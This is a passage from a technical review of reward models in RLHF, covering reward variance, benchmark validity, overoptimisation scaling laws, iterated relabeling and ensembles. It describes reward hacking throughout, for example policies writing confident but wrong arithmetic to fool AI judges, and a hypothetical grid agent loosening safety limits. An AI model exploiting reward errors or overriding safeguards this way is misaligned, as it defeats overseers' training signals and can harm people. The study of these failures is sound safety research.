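| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
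| Pythia-1B, different starting policy | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |

The combined measure was the best predictor in every row, but variance alone predicted well only in the first. In the last experiment, the reward models had similar variances, so differences in variance could explain little.

The artificial model also has a large influence on the results. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five ordinary reward models for Pythia-2.8B in the same order, so only the artificial model, whose scores were deliberately multiplied by 0.001, separates the two measures. That shrinking would have almost no effect under GRPO, which divides by each group's spread and would cancel the factor. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread. They report that multiplying the rewards by a larger number didn't change the trends in preliminary tests.

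The experiment shows more firmly that it matters which answers are used to measure accuracy. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers ranked those answers better than any other learned model did, but it was the worst at ranking the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who uses an AI labeler can cheaply avoid part of this problem by having it compare the policy's own answers.

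AI labels could produce something like the artificial model by accident, because random mistakes shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order of the scores. The earlier labeler with clustered mistakes had an error rate of 5% on easy questions and 45% on hard ones. If correct labels would favor the better answer 80% of the time, the score gap is 1.21 on the easy questions and 0.12 on the hard ones, so the reward variance is about 100 times lower on the hard questions. Unless training corrects for the spread of rewards on each question, the policy would learn mostly from the easy ones.

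### Different policies need different reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies with four publicly available reward models. The table shows the improvement in true reward, with each reward model's score on the RewardBench test in brackets. The Llama models marked "Instruct" had already gone through their developer's own training.

| Policy | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
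|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, but no model was best for all six. Some of the differences are too small to be reliable, especially in the last row.

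High reward variance helps a policy learn quickly, but what it learns still depends on the reward model's accuracy. RM-Gemma, for example, had the highest reward variance with all six policies, and the score it gave rose the most during training each time. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and training with it raised the true reward the least for four policies and the second-least for the other two.

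### Where accuracy matters more

The advantage of a less accurate model with high variance is also temporary. True quality stopped rising sooner with a learned reward model than with the true reward, and in some cases it could fall if training went on long enough. Accurate models typically reached a given level of true quality with a smaller KL divergence.

Accuracy matters most in best-of-N selection, where the size of the gaps between scores has no effect. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for best-of-N selection. In the example with four answers, choosing the best of four samples gives an average true value of 0.90 with model one and 0.84 with model two. Model one is therefore better for selecting answers, even though it was 36 times slower at training the policy. A developer who uses best-of-N as a quick test of a reward model could therefore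 pick one that trains a policy slowly.

### Mistakes that speed up learning

A wrong score can sometimes train a policy faster than the right one. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an exact formula for when this happens in a simpler method than reinforcement learning. In success conditioning, the policy produces many attempts, and a developer trains it to imitate the ones that count as successes. The developer can define success by the true goal or by a proxy, a substitute that is easier to measure or more selective. At each step, the first-order improvement from the proxy, as a share of the improvement from the true goal, is

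$$\frac{\text{improvement with the proxy}}{\text{improvement with the true goal}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}} \times \text{correlation}$$

Russo calls $I$ action-influence. It measures how much the chance of success varies among the policy's possible actions, relative to the average chance, and $\tilde I$ is the same quantity for the proxy. The correlation measures how closely the proxy tracks the true objective across those actions. A proxy therefore helps when its gain in action-influence outweighs the loss from imperfect correlation.

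The formula can be applied to the four answers by treating each score as the chance that an answer counts as a success:

| Success defined by | Influence factor | Correlation | Improvement relative to true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model one | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Model two | 1.22 | 0.88 | 1.07 |

Model two trains the policy slightly better than the true values do, despite its mistake. Model one ranks every answer correctly, but its scores have a correlation of only 0.25 with the true values because most of the variation in them comes from the garbled answer.

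Russo also shows that a proxy can improve a policy at one threshold and harm it at a higher one. In a simulated choice among 100 options, 99 have an average reward of 0.5 but often give very high or very low rewards, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Counting only fairly high rewards as successes favors the reliable option and improves the policy more than using the true goal does. If the threshold is too high, the volatile options pass it more often than the reliable one, and the policy gets worse. Russo proves the formula for exact success conditioning, so it is only an analogy for reinforcement learning with a reward model, which most of the evidence here concerns.

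Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, find a similar effect in reinforcement learning itself. They study a policy that rarely gives an excellent answer, worth 1, and more often gives a mediocre one, worth 0.8. All other answers are worth −1. Training on these true values first makes the mediocre answer more likely, because the policy gives it so much more often. As the average reward rises toward 0.8, the excellent answer becomes even rarer and its advantage over the average shrinks. Progress can then stall for arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight to the excellent one.

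The effect depends on how the answers are related. If the mediocre answer resembles the excellent one, learning it doesn't necessarily hinder learning the excellent one. The proof also assumes a simplified policy, a single question and exact gradients.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while giving a point only for meeting both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, the two scoring rules tended to work equally well. A program can check such constraints, so this experiment didn't need a reward model.

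A wrong score usually has a negligible effect if it is below the policy's average score, even on an answer that the policy often gives. But a bad answer with a middling score can do harm if it is common, because the policy may get stuck on it even though the best answer scores higher. Accuracy counts all of these mistakes equally.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the accuracy of these reward models by training them for different numbers of steps, then evaluated the policies with three other reward models. For all three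 qualities, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

The evaluators are the study's main weakness. They were only 69.6% accurate on relevance, 77.8% on factuality and 70.9% on completeness, though Chen and colleagues call them highly accurate. The best reward models used for training reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the evaluators were hardly more accurate than the models they were supposed to check. If a relevance evaluator with 69.6% accuracy made its mistakes at random, a true difference of 5 points between two policies would look like a difference of 2. Systematic mistakes could lead it to score the worse policy higher.

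The method of varying accuracy is also a problem, because training a reward model for longer may change the spread of its scores as well as its accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate models cause overfitting, but they didn't test this separately. Reward variance is another possible explanation, and their results give it mixed support. The best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more varied rewards than the most accurate ones, but the best one for factuality gave less varied rewards. These figures measure how rewards varied over the course of training, not among answers to the same question, so they can't show whether variance is the explanation.

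The researchers also looked for the best result among many combinations of accuracy and training time, all on one dataset. Because the evaluators were noisy, the best result may partly reflect luck, and a lucky result is more likely to come from the middle of the accuracy range, which has more combinations than the top. The study is evidence that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best one to train with, but it doesn't show that a developer should prefer a less accurate one.

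### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Most questions in its benchmark have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same policy, and the benchmark score correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87.

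The benchmark was a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and direct preference optimization on the same preference data raised a comparable model to 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give poor results. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, with averages close to 60.3.

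Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all. These had been trained from a different version of the language model than the policy, or on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy's model family rather than simply download the top-ranked model. They found the same contrast between best-of-N and reinforcement learning on other benchmarks.

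Shang and colleagues found even weaker links. They trained each of four policies, from three model families, with 13 reward models, and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They also designed a version of accuracy that ignores a wrongly ranked pair if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative, even though the researchers measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to train the policies.

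*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from AI judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The verdict serves directly as the reward. The paper compares two judges with nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B 74.7%. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

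Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, when a user says a presentation went terribly, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained with this judge might learn to use more bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On the same benchmark, RRM-32B's reasons didn't match the reference reasons in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

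Across the judges tested, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, much of this difference comes from the one policy that collapsed. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure, so checking the reasons still helps, but ordinary accuracy looks much more useful than it did with all the judges included. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so the stricter measure may partly reflect how closely a judge resembles Gemini.

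## How hard the model is trained against the reward

A reward model's mistakes can be too rare to affect its accuracy and still ruin a policy, because training searches for high scores and some of the highest may belong to answers that the reward model misjudges. Suppose that the quality of a policy's ordinary answers has a standard deviation of one point and that the reward model ranks these answers perfectly. One answer in 1,000 is bad, three points below average, but has a feature that earns it a higher score than any ordinary answer. This reward model ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. Best-of-N selection with it gives these results:

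| Answers per question (N) | Chance of picking a flawed answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | −3.0 |

A developer who tested the reward model only by having it pick the best of 100 answers would conclude that the labels were good enough, but when the same model picks from 1,000 answers, the results are worse than with no selection. Reinforcement learning can cause the same harm, because a flawed answer that the policy gives once in 1,000 attempts can become its usual answer.

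### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. (They are a different team from the Gao and colleagues who reversed labels at random.) Asking people to rate a policy at many points in training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers and later supplied the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels, then optimized a policy against each one.

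As optimisation continued, the true reward rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller models' scores went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The true reward, measured from its starting value, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early improvement and $b$ the strength of overoptimisation. Each method has its own values of both.

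For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. With $a = 1$, raising $b$ from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the peak from $d = 5$ to $d = 2.5$ and halves its height:

| $d$ | True reward, $b = 0.1$ | True reward, $b = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 5 | 2.5 (peak) | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 |

The two reward models look almost equally good at $d = 1$, but at $d = 5$ one gives its best result and the other has lost all its gains. In best-of-N selection, $d = 2.5$ corresponds to about 1,400 answers per question and $d = 5$ to about 200 billion, so a developer using this method with the better model would never reach its peak in practice.

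The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, which is more sensitive to $b$. With $a = 1$, raising $b$ from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the peak from $d = 20$ to $d = 2.7$ and lowers its height from 5.0 to 1.4. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so the same $d$ doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The formula probably fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

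Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

All the labels in this experiment were correct, because the same larger reward model supplied them and scored the policies. Overoptimisation still occurred because the smaller reward models had to predict how the larger one would score answers unlike those in the training data.

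Random errors in the scores would not explain the fall. Suppose each score is the answer's quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution. When the policy's score rises, the share of the rise that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, quality rises half as much as the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall in quality mainly to answers unfamiliar to the reward model. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. In their interpretation, ordinary noise lowers $a$, while failures on unfamiliar answers produce $b$.

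When a developer uses AI labels, there is also a gap between the labeler's preferences and people's. The experiment does not include this gap, so its curves show how well a policy satisfies the source of the labels. People's own ratings could peak earlier than these curves do.

### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ worked for every reward model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. More labels also gave higher true rewards and less overoptimisation, although the coefficients did not follow as regular a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but repeating the same labels four times in training made no difference.

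The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than it has confirmed the exact formulas. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits policies trained without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. But a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well.

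The scorer's size also seems to matter when the scorer is an AI judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies directly on judges' pairwise verdicts. An earlier version, which used creative writing tasks, found that the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was already much larger than the policy.

The most useful revision concerns the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple limit. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, so the labels can't help a policy do better than pick the best of those answers. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean. A KL divergence of $K$ imposes a similar limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

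$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. The amount of training that the labels can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of their number. Each doubling of the labels justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, trained much smaller reward models on the labels, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with each. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The results clearly show steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. They barely distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas.

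The trend persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on close pairs. By the earlier formula for random reversals, 300,000 labels with that error rate are equivalent to about 32,000 clean ones. That reduction would lower $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 9%. This estimate is rough and doesn't cover patterned errors, which more labels would reinforce.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. Their theory also predicts that answer quality levels off as optimization against the reward model increases, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it eventually fell. The theory assumes an ideal reward model that scores each answer at its expected quality given the labels. A real reward model can be confidently wrong about answers its labels don't cover.

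### Small policies against fixed AI judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school arithmetic problems. A fixed AI judge read each solution without seeing the right answer, and the reward rose with the judge's confidence that the solution was correct. The study tested 12 judge-policy pairings, using eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It used no reward model, so it is indirect evidence about AI labels.

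The judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but no pairing's average accuracy on 200 new arithmetic problems ever rose by more than 0.04. The table shows five of the pairings over the first 150 training steps. Discrimination is the chance that the judge initially scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. The last column gives the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers as a share of the largest possible rise.

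| Judge | Policy | Discrimination | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.76 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.89 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.33 | 0.37 |
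| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.87 | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.61 | 0.41 |

The policies learned to write fluent, confident solutions that contained an arithmetic slip or set up the problem wrongly. Exploitation tended to be less deep against judges with better discrimination, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. A judge's size did not reliably predict its resistance. With the smaller policy, the depth of exploitation was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge.

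Wang also trained both policies with true rewards, based on whether the final answer was right. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 new problems, so its lack of progress under the AI judges was due to their rewards. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges may reflect the short training or its limited ability. Those factors don't explain its collapse under the weakest judges, because with true rewards it still scored 0.32 after 150 steps.

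The setting was also unusually easy to exploit because Wang used no KL penalty and the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. The study covers a single task, with two to four runs per pairing. Because the pairings share judges and policies, the correlation is less certain than its interval suggests. The results also don't match the curve that Gao and colleagues found, because accuracy never clearly rose before it fell. Apparently, a judge with blind spots from the start can mislead a policy without any useful early phase in which to stop training.

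### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is the usual protection against overoptimisation, but in the OpenAI experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with different penalties had the same true reward whenever they had the same KL divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence but didn't raise the maximum true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

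Stopping training at the right point is difficult because the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall. A developer could ask the AI labeler to compare the policy's newest answers with earlier ones. This would show when the reward model no longer matched the labeler's preferences, but the developer would need human ratings to tell whether the labeler still agreed with people.

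Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely. They split each score into true quality $V$ and error $X$. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

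With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can raise its average score by any amount while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and gaining no real quality. It can do this by occasionally giving an answer with an enormous error. Suppose it gives answers with an error above $t$ with probability $10/t$, which raises the average score by at least about 10 points. The table compares the KL divergence this takes when the starting probability of such an error is $t^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

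| Error above | How often the policy gives such answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty almost disappears as the errors get larger. With the light tail, this strategy requires about 10 units of KL divergence however large the errors are, and gaining 10 points by any strategy requires at least about 7.6 units.

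Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring random text and, for one of them, text from a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring text. Using the best result 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13 units and the average score by less than 0.03 points. A more powerful search might have found something worse, and future reward models could have heavier tails. A developer can rule out the extreme case by limiting scores to a fixed range, but this may hide real differences between very good answers.

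Light tails alone don't make training safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. They suspect that independence failed in the OpenAI experiments. In their illustration, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, so a policy trained hard enough ends up no better than average. Patterned labels create this dependence because some kinds of answer get much larger errors than others.

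### Fresh labels on the policy's new answers

New labels can move the peak itself. The developer collects comparisons of the trained policy's latest answers, retrains the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and the coefficients stay the same, the final reward is

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

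With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $d = 10$, one round leaves the policy 1.5 points below where it started, while four rounds leave it 5.4 points above. Each extra round adds less, because $\log k$ grows by 0.69 from one round to two but by only 0.29 from three to four. The formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model and a 410-million-parameter policy. After one round, true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the original model each round, true reward after four rounds stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still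 showed some overoptimisation.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Part of the benefit may come from having more labels, since the first round had only 1,000, and the OpenAI reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all the rounds but kept the total constant, the results were only slightly better than with the newest labels alone. Training a reward model on 4,000 labels from the first policy's answers would show how much of the gain depends on fresh labels.

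New labels did not reliably fix a policy that had already overoptimised. Policies initialised from the previous round's policy started with its flaws and less varied answers, and they failed to recover after overoptimising again in the second round. Restarting from the original model was safer, although whatever the policy had learned was lost.

A developer may be able to fix a flawed reward without relabelling everything. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the flawed reward and learns a correction to add to it. The method compares the trained policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, because exploitation is most likely to show there. It discourages changes to the reward where the original ranked a pair correctly, and mainly lowers the reward of the rejected behaviour where the original ranked the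 pair wrongly. This needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but the experiments used simulated preferences in control tasks, and the original rewards were formulas written by people. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead adapts a language model's reward model during training, using the policy's changing internal representations.

AI labels are cheap enough for frequent relabeling, but the same labeler has the same biases in every round. If it overrates confident answers, the reward model will keep learning that preference from fresh labels while the policy's answers grow more and more confident.

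### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Suppose two models each overrate one answer in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer uses the lower score, only about one answer in a million will still get too high a score. If both models overrate the same answers, the second model adds no protection. Averaging the scores protects less than taking the lower one, even when the mistakes are independent, because one very high score can still pull up the average.

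Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the scores of reward models from successive rounds gave no significant improvement over using the newest one alone. When they increased the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, averaging and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they performed almost as well as pooling all the labels. These reward models differed mainly in which policy's answers they were trained on. Reward models trained on one AI labeler's judgments would also share that labeler's biases, and even different labelers often make the same mistakes.

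### More capable agents and imperfect objectives

All of these experiments used policies much weaker than current models. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the danger grows with capability. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and chooses whatever it expects to produce the highest-scoring outcome. Under a flawed objective, some unusual outcomes score highly but are terrible for people. A weak agent can't do much harm because it can't bring those outcomes about, but a very capable one can. In their example, an agent running a power grid is rewarded for avoiding outages, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns.

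Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective must contain about people's true preferences for the agent to stay safe:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(v_0)\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value and $v_0$ is roughly the value of pursuing an objective unrelated to people's preferences. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables with the probabilities shown. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v_0$ is 0.001 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 4 million labels. Marklund and colleagues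 think the real requirement is vastly larger.

The theorem's assumptions make the problem harder than it may be in practice. The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, whereas real reward models depend on broader generalisation. The theorem also assumes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and an agent that maximises it exactly. A reward model that scores the text of a chat answer fits these assumptions less well than one that scores the results of an agent's work over weeks.

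The same paper proves that weak optimisation can still be useful. However tight the limit on how much information an objective can carry about people's preferences, some objective within that limit improves on an uninformed policy if the agent pursues it weakly enough. Marklund and colleagues suggest KL penalties and early stopping as ways to keep optimisation weak, but both limit how much the agent can achieve. They suggest that continuing to learn people's preferences during training might reduce the risk with less loss of capability.
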